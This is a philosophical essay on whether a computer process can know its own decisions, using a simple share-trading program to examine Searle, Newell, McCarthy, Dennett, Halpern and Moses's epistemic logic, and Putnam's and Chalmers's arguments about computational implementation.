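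Searle's best objection to the systems reply is that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, then stomachs, hearts and livers would understand too. At some level of description, a stomach also processes information. The fact that a stomach takes in food while the room takes in Chinese doesn't separate the two cases, because to the man the Chinese is no more informative than food. The neuron argument doesn't answer this objection, because it allows wholes to know what their parts don't but gives no way to tell which wholes do.

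### Somebody else in the room

According to a variant of the systems reply, if anyone understands Chinese, it is a separate mind that the running program creates, and neither the man nor the whole room understands it. Marvin Minsky and, separately, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher suggested this in 1980, the year Searle's argument appeared, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the virtual mind reply. A common analogy is a video game console, which can run a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English without being either character.

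Cole, who wrote that encyclopedia entry, argues for it by asking more personal questions than Searle, whose examples are all about a customer in a restaurant. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The man's height, memories and opinion of Mao don't affect the answers that come out. So if the answers express anyone's beliefs, those beliefs belong to someone other than the man.

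Cole then supposes that the program also answers questions in Korean. The Korean answers show different memories and wishes from the Chinese ones, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. That would be evidence of two minds. Neither mind could be identical to the system, because the system would then have to both know and not know Korean. Cole concludes that minds in general are more abstract than the things that produce them.

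The argument establishes who the knower would be if there were one, but not that there is one. Two characters in a novel can also disagree about everything and have heights unrelated to the novelist's, yet neither understands anything. Unlike the novel, the room can answer questions nobody has asked before, but Searle and his critics disagreed about whether that requires understanding. Other critics reject virtual minds altogether. Roger Penrose does not believe that computation can account for consciousness, and Stevan Harnad dismisses virtual minds as a heroic resort to metaphysics.

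By Cole's test, the trading program's decision seems, oddly, to be the programmer's. A clerk who carries out the eleven steps by hand may detest shares without affecting the order, so the decision is not the clerk's. But the limit of 100 reflects the programmer's opinion of the share. There is less reason here to suppose a third party exists, because the program's answers contain nothing the programmer didn't put there. If a program had memories and preferences its programmer had never heard of, the programmer would be a poorer candidate, but the process would still be only one of several others.

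### Newell's ladder

The process view still needs an account of when a higher-level thing is real and when it knows something. Allen Newell offered one in August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) asked what a system has when it has knowledge, and looked for the answer in how engineers already describe computers.

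Engineers describe a computer at several levels, one above another. Newell defined a level by its medium, which the system processes; its components, which do the processing; its laws of composition, which govern how the components are assembled; and its laws of behaviour, which determine what the assembled system will do. At the register level, the medium is rows of bits, and the components are registers and the units that add and compare. Paths that carry bits connect the components, and the behaviour follows the rules of logic. At the next level up, the symbol level, the medium is symbols and expressions, the components are memories and operations, and the machine carries out instructions in sequence. Programmers work at this level.

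Newell proposed adding one more level on top. The list of levels below leaves out a few of his subdivisions and shows what happens at step 2 of the trading program.

| Level | Medium | Step 2 of the trading program |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Electrons | Charge builds up in some transistors and they begin to conduct |
| Circuit | Current and voltage | The voltage on the flag wire goes high |
| Logic | Bits | 01100010 and 01100100 go in and a 1 comes out |
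| Symbol | Symbols and expressions | The program compares the price with 100 |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | The agent finds that the share is cheap enough to buy |

Each level has two definitions. One uses only the level's own terms, which is why a programmer can write the three lines without knowing any electronics. The other describes how the level is built from the one below. Newell thought that both definitions must exist and agree, and that neither is more basic.

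Newell held that levels reflect the physical world and are not "a point of view that exists solely in the eye of the beholder". His first reason was that a system has to be of a special kind to have the next level up. Most conceivable electronic circuits have no description as logic circuits, and most arrangements of registers have no description as machines that run programs. By contrast, people can consider only the mass of any object and ignore what it looks like. His second reason was that engineers can't create a new level between two existing ones just by thinking of it, because whether anyone can reliably build such things depends partly on nature.

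Newell shows that circuits with a logic level differ physically from circuits without one. This is a reasonable answer to Searle's example of the stomach, because having an input and an output does not give something a symbol level, any more than wiring parts together makes a logic circuit. It is a less complete answer to his claim that nothing is a symbol until somebody treats it as one. Searle could accept the physical difference and still deny that it consists in handling 0s and 1s.

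### The trading program as an agent

At the knowledge level, the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and actions it can perform. Its behaviour follows a single law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell deliberately left out any mechanism so that the law would work for someone who doesn't know what is going on inside the system.

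The principle of rationality can be applied to the trading program. Suppose the agent's goal is to own more of the share whenever it costs less than 100 and the account can pay for it. The agent knows the price is 98, the account holds 6,000, and sending 50 down line 7 buys 50 shares. The principle therefore predicts that it will buy. Someone could make this prediction without seeing any of the program's instructions, and it would also hold for a program in another language or for the clerk with the tables.

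Newell admitted that such predictions often fail. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady or the Tiger?*, in which a man has to open one of two doors. A tiger is behind one, and a woman he will have to marry is behind the other. The princess who loves him knows what is behind each door and signals which to choose. She doesn't want him to die, but the woman is her chief rival. Even a complete list of what the princess knows and wants would not reveal which door she chose. Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" for this reason, and because it treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it knows. This assumption works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, but is a poor guide to what they will conclude from new mathematical axioms in a short time.

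The trading program has the opposite problem. The description fits perfectly, but only because it has so little content. If line 7 goes dead while line 8 leads to another broker, an agent that wanted the shares and knew about line 8 would use it, but the program keeps sending 50 down line 7. An observer can save the description by adding that the agent doesn't know about line 8, or doesn't know that line 7 is dead or that orders sometimes fail. After enough of these additions, the goals and knowledge only repeat the three lines of program text.

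Newell thought that a knowledge-level description can suit a very simple component because its designer has limited its goals and surroundings so much. That seems right, and it makes knowledge a matter of degree. A program that checked whether its shares had arrived, tried a second broker and waited when the exchange was closed would need outside help less often. If any running process knows what it is buying, it will be more like that program than the three-line one.

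### Knowledge that nobody can point to

Newell's definition of knowledge is awkward for the process view. He defined it as "Whatever can be ascribed to an agent, such that its behavior can be computed" by the principle of rationality. He described an observer who attributes knowledge and goals to an agent and predicts what it will do. The agent and the observer each contain only a system of symbols, and no physical structure in either is the knowledge.

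His reason was that no memory can hold all the knowledge as a list. A chess position is small and finite, but there is no end to what a good player may be able to tell from it, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were gone. The player works out these facts as they become relevant. So knowledge corresponds to stored data together with the processes that can extract something from it, and an observer who doesn't know the processes can't say in advance how much they can extract.

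Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the machine. He noticed that this was close to the view of Daniel Dennett, who had also explained the beliefs of machines by the predictions they allow, but he objected that Dennett left the levels in the eye of the beholder. It's not obvious that Newell's own definition avoids this objection. However, he wrote that knowledge "can be ascribed", which doesn't require anyone to ascribe it. The observer in his account is also an agent, and has knowledge in the same way as the machine. If knowledge needed an actual observer, this observer would need another, and so on without end.

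Elsewhere in the address Newell set a stricter standard. He explained that when researchers say a theorem-proving program knows the distributive law, they mean that some structure in the program holds the law and helped to select the action in the way the principle of rationality describes. A program can meet the looser standard without meeting this one. For example, a program might buy fifty shares at noon every weekday, during a month in which the noon price always happens to be below 100. An observer who credits it with wanting cheap shares and knowing the price will predict every purchase that month. By the stricter standard the observer is wrong, because nothing in the program holds the price.

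The second standard suits the process view much better because it makes knowledge depend on what is inside the machine. But Newell described a structure "that we view as holding" the knowledge, and he conceded that his theory assumes symbols are about things. He thought the explanation of how they come to be about things belonged at the symbol level and below. Searle raised that question with the man and the hamburger, so the knowledge level can't be used to answer it.

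### Wetness

Defenders of machine minds sometimes make the neuron argument using water as the example. A single water molecule isn't wet, but water is, and a mind might likewise emerge from computation whose parts have no mind. Lerchner accepts that wetness emerges from molecules, and says it arises directly from what they physically do. But on his account a computation is a description of physical events, and making a description more complicated doesn't turn it into the thing it describes.

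This is true of descriptions, and defenders of the process view can accept it. The three lines of program text can't buy a share by themselves. But the process view is about the running program, which consists of changing voltages that draw current and warm the chip. These voltages are as physical as water, and if knowledge emerges from anything here, it emerges from them.

Lerchner would reply that the voltages are real but that calling them a comparison of prices is the mapmaker's description. Bishop (2026) similarly argues in *From Maps to Metabolism* that physical facts alone do not determine where a system ends, which of its states count as separate, or how to interpret them. This may be correct, but then Lerchner's case depends entirely on the argument about mapmakers, and the wetness of water gives no new reason to anyone whom that argument did not convince.

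The comparison is more useful for asking what sort of property knowledge is, a question Lerchner passes over quickly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about consciousness in AI, points out that some simulations are the real thing. A simulated hurricane gets nobody wet and a simulated tikka masala is not a meal, but digital currency is real currency and a simulated calculator does calculate. Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on the level at which the phenomenon exists. People who liken the mind to the hurricane and people who liken it to the calculator have each assumed an answer about the level at which the mind exists.

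*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a weather simulation only describes wetness, whereas water swirling in a basin is an actual whirlpool, with wetness and momentum, because the water is really there. But the example can also be used against this argument, because mercury swirling in a basin is a whirlpool too, and a finger dipped in it comes out dry. So the wetness comes from the liquid, while the whirling comes from the way the liquid moves.

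The process view requires that knowledge not depend on what the process is made of. Nobody knows whether consciousness meets that condition. It seems somewhat more likely that knowledge does, because truth and reliability depend on how a state is connected to the exchange, not on what the state is made of. It is still doubtful whether the process has beliefs, and whether a belief can be justified without experience.

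### What the process could know about its own choice

Knowledge of a decision is harder to fit into Newell's scheme than knowledge of prices and shares, because he defined what an agent knows in terms of its environment, where its goals lie. An observer can use the principle of rationality to infer that the agent selected the purchase and why, but it does not follow that the agent knows either of these things.

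Newell discussed one case of a program that reports on itself, borrowed from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The program learns that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number, and that Pat dialled it. It should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number. It should also say that it does not know whether Pat knows Mary's number, since Pat may not know that the two numbers are the same. Newell observed that the program has to model itself to say this. It must mark off which of its data structures contain what it knows about Pat. Finding out what the program itself knows is then the same kind of problem as finding out what Pat knows.

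The trading program has no model of itself, and the neuron argument doesn't help here, because the objection is now about what the whole program knows rather than what each instruction knows. By Newell's test, a program lacks a piece of knowledge if no amount of processing, by its current processes on its current data, would produce the action that the knowledge would make possible. Suppose the action is correctly answering whether the missing 4,900 went on shares or on a withdrawal. The run has left nothing in the store that would distinguish the two, so all eleven instructions together could produce the correct answer only by luck.

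## The view that knowledge is truly ascribed wherever it explains behaviour

On the ascription view, people say that a machine knows something, usually to predict or repair it, and the facts about the machine make the statement true or false, much as a patient's condition makes a doctor's diagnosis of measles true or false. Newell came close to this view with his concept of the knowledge level. The view needs a standard for telling true ascriptions from false ones, and its defenders have proposed several.

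### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", uses a thermostat as a deliberately provocative example in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy credits it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even beliefs about its own beliefs, so it can believe that the room is too hot without believing that it believes this.

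McCarthy holds that we can legitimately say a machine believes something if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Such a statement can be legitimate but not very useful. It hardly helps us understand a single thermostat, because anyone can understand the mechanism without it. It helps a little more with thermostats in general, which measure temperature in different ways but all have the same three beliefs.

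McCarthy found a better example in his own heating system. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. But the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the water and couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it couldn't, since it had no way to report the failure or allow for it. The same is true of the trading program when line 7 goes dead.

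McCarthy doubted that any single formula could define belief for every machine, so he proposed standards for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, include their own obvious consequences and change sensibly as information comes in. They should also help explain the machine's behaviour, on the assumption that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller one is better, so a stone has no beliefs because its behaviour can be explained just as well without them. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher. The solver can't prove that a solution is the only one, but two different readings of a long message almost never both make sense.

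By these standards the trading program might believe that the price is 98. Adding a belief that it has decided to buy would not help explain what it does, so the preference for fewer beliefs rules that belief out. McCarthy's definition of a free action is easier to meet. An action is free if the machine would not have performed it if its belief "I should do X now" had been the opposite. If an observer treats the flag at step 3 as that belief, the order was free, because a flag of 0 would have stopped the order. So on McCarthy's account the program could have chosen to buy without believing anything about its choice.

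### The stockbroker and the Martians

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett counts a thing as a believer in the full sense if a method he calls the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

This view seems to let us ascribe knowledge to far too many things. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answers that this prediction gives us no information, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

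The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder problem by imagining Martians who understood physics so well that they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. People might then seem to have beliefs only for observers less clever than the Martians. Dennett imagines the Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict each movement of the broker's fingers and each vibration of the vocal cords. But they have missed something real unless they also see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective".

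The trading program's order would have had the same effect if a clerk had sent it. That makes the order a real pattern in the market, but weak evidence that the sender knows anything. There is more to explain about a broker, who calls again if the line is busy but hangs up on hearing that the client has died. The broker's beliefs and wants explain why such different actions go together.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter requirement, that talk of what something wants and thinks must unite behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal meets this requirement when it seeks food, because it does so in many ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The trading program seems to fail it, because the program sends every order by the same eleven steps, and those steps already account for everything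 the orders have in common.

### Why a pattern is not a fiction

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that beliefs are not convenient fictions, even if they are whatever makes prediction work. He compares them to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not a part you could find by cutting the chair open, but a statement about where it is can be right or wrong.

Dennett also offers a test for when a pattern is real. Describing a picture of ten rows of ninety dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots alternate between ten black and ten white, "ten black, ten white, repeat" is a much shorter description. If a few dots are wrong, the short description needs a list of exceptions, and with enough errors the list grows so long that the description saves nothing. He counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has thought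 of that description.

His larger example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells that are on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next moment, and every other cell is off. In principle, a computer built out of such cells could play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule alone would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of moments, but someone who recognised it as a chess player could look for a good move instead, at the risk of being wrong if the program plays badly.

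Dennett thinks that this saving separates belief from astrology, which also claims to find patterns in human affairs. He remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them. He places himself between Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs must be structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who thought that the pattern exists only for the people who see it.

On this middle position, there may not always be an answer to what a person or a machine had decided. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who explain a woman called Ella by somewhat different beliefs and wants. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Jones may have been right on enough other occasions to do as well as Brown in the long run. Dennett accepts that in such a case there may be no further fact about which beliefs were really hers. Millhouse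 (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account supports, and proposes that a system really has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into it. Such a program is easy to write for the share price, since it only has to read position 200 as a binary number.

### Knowledge across possible runs

Network engineers often say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows its message has arrived and can delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990) defined this use of "knows" precisely in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, and Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) developed the definition in their book *Reasoning About Knowledge*.

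A process's local state is all the information it has access to at a given moment. A run is one complete way in which the whole system, including its surroundings, could develop over time, and a point is a moment in a run. The definition is then:

*Process i knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point, in every possible run, where i's local state is the same.*

If s<sub>i</sub>(r, t) is the local state of process i in run r at time t, and K<sub>i</sub>φ means that i knows φ, this becomes:

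K<sub>i</sub>φ is true at (r, t) if and only if φ is true at every (r′, t′) with s<sub>i</sub>(r′, t′) = s<sub>i</sub>(r, t)

Points with the same local state are points that the process can't tell apart, and it knows whatever is true at all of them.

Suppose the trading program also keeps a record in position 202. The record is 0 at first, becomes 1 when the program sends the order, and becomes 2 when the exchange's confirmation arrives. Messages can get lost. Moment 1 is before the program sends the order. At moment 2, the exchange has had time to act but not to reply. By moment 3, any confirmation that wasn't lost has arrived.

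| Run | What happens | Record at moment 1 | Record at moment 2 | Record at moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The exchange sells the shares and the confirmation arrives | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | The order gets lost and there is no sale | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | The exchange sells the shares but the confirmation gets lost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | The price is 103 and the program sends no order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In run A at moment 2, the exchange has already sold the shares and the record is 1. The process's whole local state, including the record, is the same in runs B and C at moments 2 and 3. The program has sent an order at all of these points, so the process knows that it ordered. But there was no sale in run B, so the process in run A doesn't yet know that it bought the shares. At moment 3 the record is 2, which happens only in run A, so the process then knows that it bought them. In run C, the process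 never finds out whether it bought them.

If the exchange sometimes confirms a purchase that never took place, the table needs another run, in which the record is 2 but there was no purchase. The process then no longer knows that it bought in run A, although nothing in run A has changed. The person who draws up the table decides which runs to include, but whether the exchange can make this mistake is a fact about the exchange. In practice designers leave out remote possibilities, because otherwise a process would know almost nothing about the world outside it. People don't have to rule out every remote possibility either. Someone whose broker is nearly always right can normally know from the broker's letter that a purchase went through.

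The definition also leads to results that don't depend on a convenient choice of words. Halpern and Moses discuss two generals who will win only if they attack together, and whose messages may be captured on the way. If some plan guaranteed a joint attack, there would be a smallest number of messages that was enough. The general who sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the other would have to attack even if it did not. Fewer messages would then have been enough, which is a contradiction. The only remaining possibility is a plan that needs no messages, and the generals had no plan to attack beforehand. Halpern and Moses explain this through common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Messages that may get lost can't create common knowledge. This limits what any network that relies on such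 messages can do, whether or not anyone describes it in terms of knowledge, which is a good reason to think that these ascriptions describe something real.

### What the process knows about itself

The definition makes self-knowledge especially easy to ascribe. The 1 in position 202 is part of the process's local state, so position 202 holds 1 at every point where the local state is the same. The process therefore knows that position 202 holds 1. The same argument works for everything recorded in its local state.

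It also follows that the process knows what it knows:

1. Suppose the process knows φ at some point. Then φ is true at every point with the same local state.
2. From any of those points, the points with the same local state are exactly the same ones again, so the process knows φ there too.
3. "The process knows φ" is therefore true at every point with that local state, which means that the process knows that it knows φ.

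A similar argument shows that if the process doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. At moment 2 it knows that it ordered, knows that it knows this, and knows that it doesn't know whether it bought. Logicians call knowing what you know positive introspection, and knowing what you don't know negative introspection. *Reasoning About Knowledge* mentions that philosophers have objected strongly to negative introspection, and replies that there is no single true notion of knowledge, only notions suited to different uses.

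If this definition is right, a computer can easily know its own decisions, and any thermostat that knows the room is cold also knows that it knows. But McCarthy's thermostat had no beliefs about its beliefs. So people who agree that knowledge is something an outsider truly ascribes can still disagree about whether a simple machine knows anything about itself.

The original eleven steps show how little the definition requires. They leave no record of the order in the store, so if the local state is only the store, the process doesn't know that it ordered. Halpern and Moses let the modeller decide whether the local state includes the contents of memory, the program's current position in its instructions or something else. Suppose it includes the registers, the flag and the current step as well as the store. The process is then at step 11 with 98 in R1 and a flag of 0. If it had jumped there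 from step 3, R1 would hold at least 100, and if it had jumped from step 7, the flag would be 1. It can be in this state only if it sent the order, so by the definition it knows that it did. An observer could infer this from the registers, but nothing in the program makes that inference.

The process can know its reasons just as easily. The limit is 100 in every run, so the process knows that it orders only below 100. If every run also starts with a programmer who chose 100 because the share seemed to be worth 120, the process knows that too, although its instructions don't mention this reason. A brick in the server room would also know these facts, since, as Halpern and Moses point out, even a processor that can distinguish nothing at all knows every fact that is true throughout the system.

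The definition measures the information that a state carries. These results would be absurd if it were meant to say what a process can use, and Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) make this distinction clear in *What Can Machines Know?*. They call this knowledge external, because designers use it to reason about a system and the process can't answer questions from it. Because the definition measures only the information in a state, it is most useful for showing what a process does not know. If a process is in the same state whether or not it ordered, then under stricter definitions it will not normally know that it ordered either, since any correct answer it gave would be luck.

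### Knowing every consequence

Under the definition, as at Newell's knowledge level, a process knows everything that follows from what it knows, a property logicians call logical omniscience. A process that stores a 600-digit product of two prime numbers knows both primes, even if it has no way of finding them, because the primes are the same in every situation where it stores that product. People aren't logically omniscient, and Dennett allows for this by first assuming that an agent believes all the implications of its beliefs, then revising that assumption downwards.

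One repair is to require explicit knowledge. Halpern and Moses mention a possible definition under which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears in a designated part of its storage, like an entry in a database. Position 202 could then give the trading process knowledge that it ordered, but leftover values in the registers could not, and the brick would know nothing. But somebody has to designate position 202 as the place for such facts and decide that a 1 there records an order.

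Another repair, algorithmic knowledge, requires a procedure that the process can run. The process knows a fact if the procedure answers yes when asked about it, and answers yes only when the fact is true. With a few more lines of code, the trading program could read position 202 and answer yes to "Did you order?" if it finds 1 or 2. To "Did you buy?" it would answer yes if it finds 2 and "don't know" if it finds 1. It would have no answer to "Do you know that you ordered?" unless somebody also wrote a procedure for that question, so introspection is no longer automatic. The program's printed reason for buying fails this test because it can go out of date.

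Algorithmic knowledge is much closer to what people usually mean by knowing than the original definition is, because the information has to affect what the process can do. With ordinary engineering, a programmer could also give the trading program this kind of knowledge of its own order in an afternoon.

### Searle's objection that it is only "as if"

Searle thought all such ascriptions were at best figures of speech. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he calls McCarthy's claim about thermostats his all-time favourite exaggeration on behalf of the computer. He says that when he once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, McCarthy listed the three beliefs.

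In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is false. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he compared a thirsty person with a lawn that people call thirsty because nobody has watered it. The lawn only behaves as if it were thirsty. Water likewise runs downhill as if it were trying to reach the bottom, and if behaving that way were enough to have a mind, everything would have one.

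An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best, and Dennett used the remark to show that the intentional stance works a little even there. He thought that trying to separate things that really have beliefs from things that only seem to would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision. In his view, a thermostat and a person differ in degree. A simple thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most anyone should say is that it believes some A is too F. If it also had eyes to see people shivering, knew that Winnipeg is cold in December and bought its own fuel, it could do fewer and fewer other jobs, until only one interpretation was practical.

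Searle's starting point is persuasive for thermostats and lawns, but it helps less with a machine that buys its own fuel. People don't agree in advance about whether such a machine has beliefs, so he can't count its lack of beliefs among the facts from which the study of the mind begins. Dennett faces a different problem, because a prediction can succeed for the wrong reason, as it did for the program that bought shares every day at noon. He can ask for predictions in more varied situations, and those about the program would fail as soon as the noon price rose. Searle would still say that a machine that passed every such test might lack a mind, and Dennett would disagree.

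Part of the difference between knowing and seeming to know can be tested. Suppose one program answers "Did you order?" by reading position 202, and another always answers yes. Both are right on a day when they have ordered, but when the price is 103 and neither has ordered, only the program that reads the record is right. Searle could accept this and still say that neither program knows anything, because a 1 in position 202 stands for an order only to the people who arranged it that way. McCarthy similarly conceded that his thermostat could believe "the room is too cold" without understanding the concept of "too cold", because the structure of that sentence is "a part of our language, not its".

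## Does the machine or the observer fix which computation is running?

On both the process view and the ascription view, a particular program is running in the machine. Searle denies this in his second argument. If nothing settles which program is running until somebody interprets the voltages, a second interpreter could turn the trading process into a different one without touching the machine, and it would make little sense to ask what the trading process knew. The most extreme version of this claim is a theorem about ordinary objects such as rocks.

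### Putnam's rock

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that a creature's psychological states are states of an abstract machine, whatever the creature is made of. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, and an open system is one that its surroundings can affect. Since even a rock would then run every program, Putnam concluded that running the right program can't be what gives something a mind.

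Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, retraces the construction with an automaton that only switches back and forth between two states, A and B. Suppose a rock is to run it for seven minutes, starting at noon.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly.
2. Let s<sub>1</sub> be the collection of all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s<sub>2</sub> the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s<sub>7</sub>. Because of step 1, no two collections overlap.
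3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>, and in state b whenever it is in s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>.
4. Match a with A and b with B.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's physical states | s<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>3</sub> | s<sub>4</sub> | s<sub>5</sub> | s<sub>6</sub> | s<sub>7</sub> |
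| Rock's state after grouping | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. Putnam also argued that each state causes the next, because the laws of physics and outside influences on the rock together determine what it does.

The same method works for the trading program. When the price is 98, the program goes through its eleven steps in order, so eleven minutes of the rock's history are enough. According to the mapping, the rock sends 50 down output line 7 in the tenth minute. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive whole numbers would work as well as a rock. The mapping only lists the steps of the computation, and the person who writes it has to know them already.

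Searle's claim that his wall was running WordStar is a less detailed version of the same idea. In a passage White quotes in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, Searle adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program in the brain.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied that an implementation must also get right what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock fails in two ways.

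The rock's transitions are unreliable. In slightly different weather, it might have gone from a into a state that belongs to neither collection. Putnam's argument that a causes b depends on knowing what reaches the rock during the following minute, and Chalmers objects that this information isn't available in advance. The state in one minute has to lead to the state in the next by itself.

The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the steps the program didn't take. If the price had been 103, the trading program would have jumped from step 3 to step 11, but the rock would have gone through the same states whatever the price. Putnam's mapping captures only a trace, the sequence of states in one run, whereas a program also determines what would happen in every other run.

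Chalmers then tried to repair Putnam's argument. He imagined that the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it has. The clock makes the transitions reliable. The dial supplies spare states, because each new setting can stand for the start of a run that never took place. Any object with both parts implements every automaton that takes no input, and most objects probably have both, since marks on a rock would serve as a dial. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because thinking requires the ability to go more than one way, and a wind-up toy can go through one fixed series of states without it.

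Inputs make imitation harder, because the next state then depends on them. Putnam accepted that a rock can't implement every automaton with inputs and outputs, but he thought that anything that gives the same output as an automaton for each input implements it. Chalmers found that this is nearly true. He imagined one machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Suppose the first machine is given a dial and a recorder that keeps every input. The recorder is in a different state after each possible series of inputs, so one can match each of its states with the state the prime tester would have reached, and by this definition the first machine is also testing for primes.

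Chalmers therefore required each component of a computer's state, which in most computers is a combination of several, to correspond to a separate region of the physical system that can vary independently. In the trading program, step 2 sets the flag according to R1. If R1 had held 103, the flag would have become 0, but a different value in R3 would not have changed the flag. An implementation has to produce the right result for every such combination. A single recorder fails the requirement because it has no separate parts. Someone could get around this by giving every part a record of all the others, but with three parts the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as long after 100 steps.

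This rules out rocks, walls, recordings of somebody else's run, and anything else that could physically exist and merely happens to go through the right states. Chalmers admitted that his definition still lets in the impossibly large imitator, and that it may exclude some real computers. Many computers use virtual memory, so the contents of position 201 can move from one place on the chip to another and have no region of their own. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that the account doesn't block arguments like Putnam's at all. Still, the definition is good enough to tell a processor from a wall, because the imitator it lets in is on the scale of 10<sup>47</sup>.

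Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program's run, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers could accept this claim, but he and Bishop disagree about whether a trace is enough. The question is puzzling when it concerns experience. Chalmers mentions a worry, raised by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, that blocking a connection a machine isn't currently using changes what the machine would have done, but it seems odd that this should change what the machine is experiencing. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) include the problem among 14 objections to consciousness in digital systems in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*.

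Knowledge is much less of a puzzle. Russell's stopped clock gives no knowledge because it would have shown the same time an hour later. If knowing the price requires a state that would have been different at a different price, a rock with the right trace doesn't know the price, whether or not it experiences anything.

### One gate, two tables

Some cases survive everything Chalmers requires. A logic gate is a small circuit that turns one or more bits into another bit. Take a gate with two inputs whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1:

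| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low = 0 | low = 0 | low = 0 |
| low = 0 | high = 1 | low = 0 |
| high = 1 | low = 0 | low = 0 |
| high = 1 | high = 1 | high = 1 |

If high means 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low = 1 | low = 1 | low = 1 |
| low = 1 | high = 0 | low = 1 |
| high = 0 | low = 1 | low = 1 |
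| high = 0 | high = 0 | high = 0 |

Both tables are correct for every possible input, and the inputs vary independently in both. Chalmers accepts results like this. He says that most systems implement more than one automaton and that an observer can choose which to mention, but that whether a given description is accurate is objective.

The two tables might be one description in two notations, like 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but this is harder to say of a gate that Shagrir describes in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. The gate distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and any other pair gives a middle output.

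| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| One low, one high | Middle | 0 and 1 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| Both high | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

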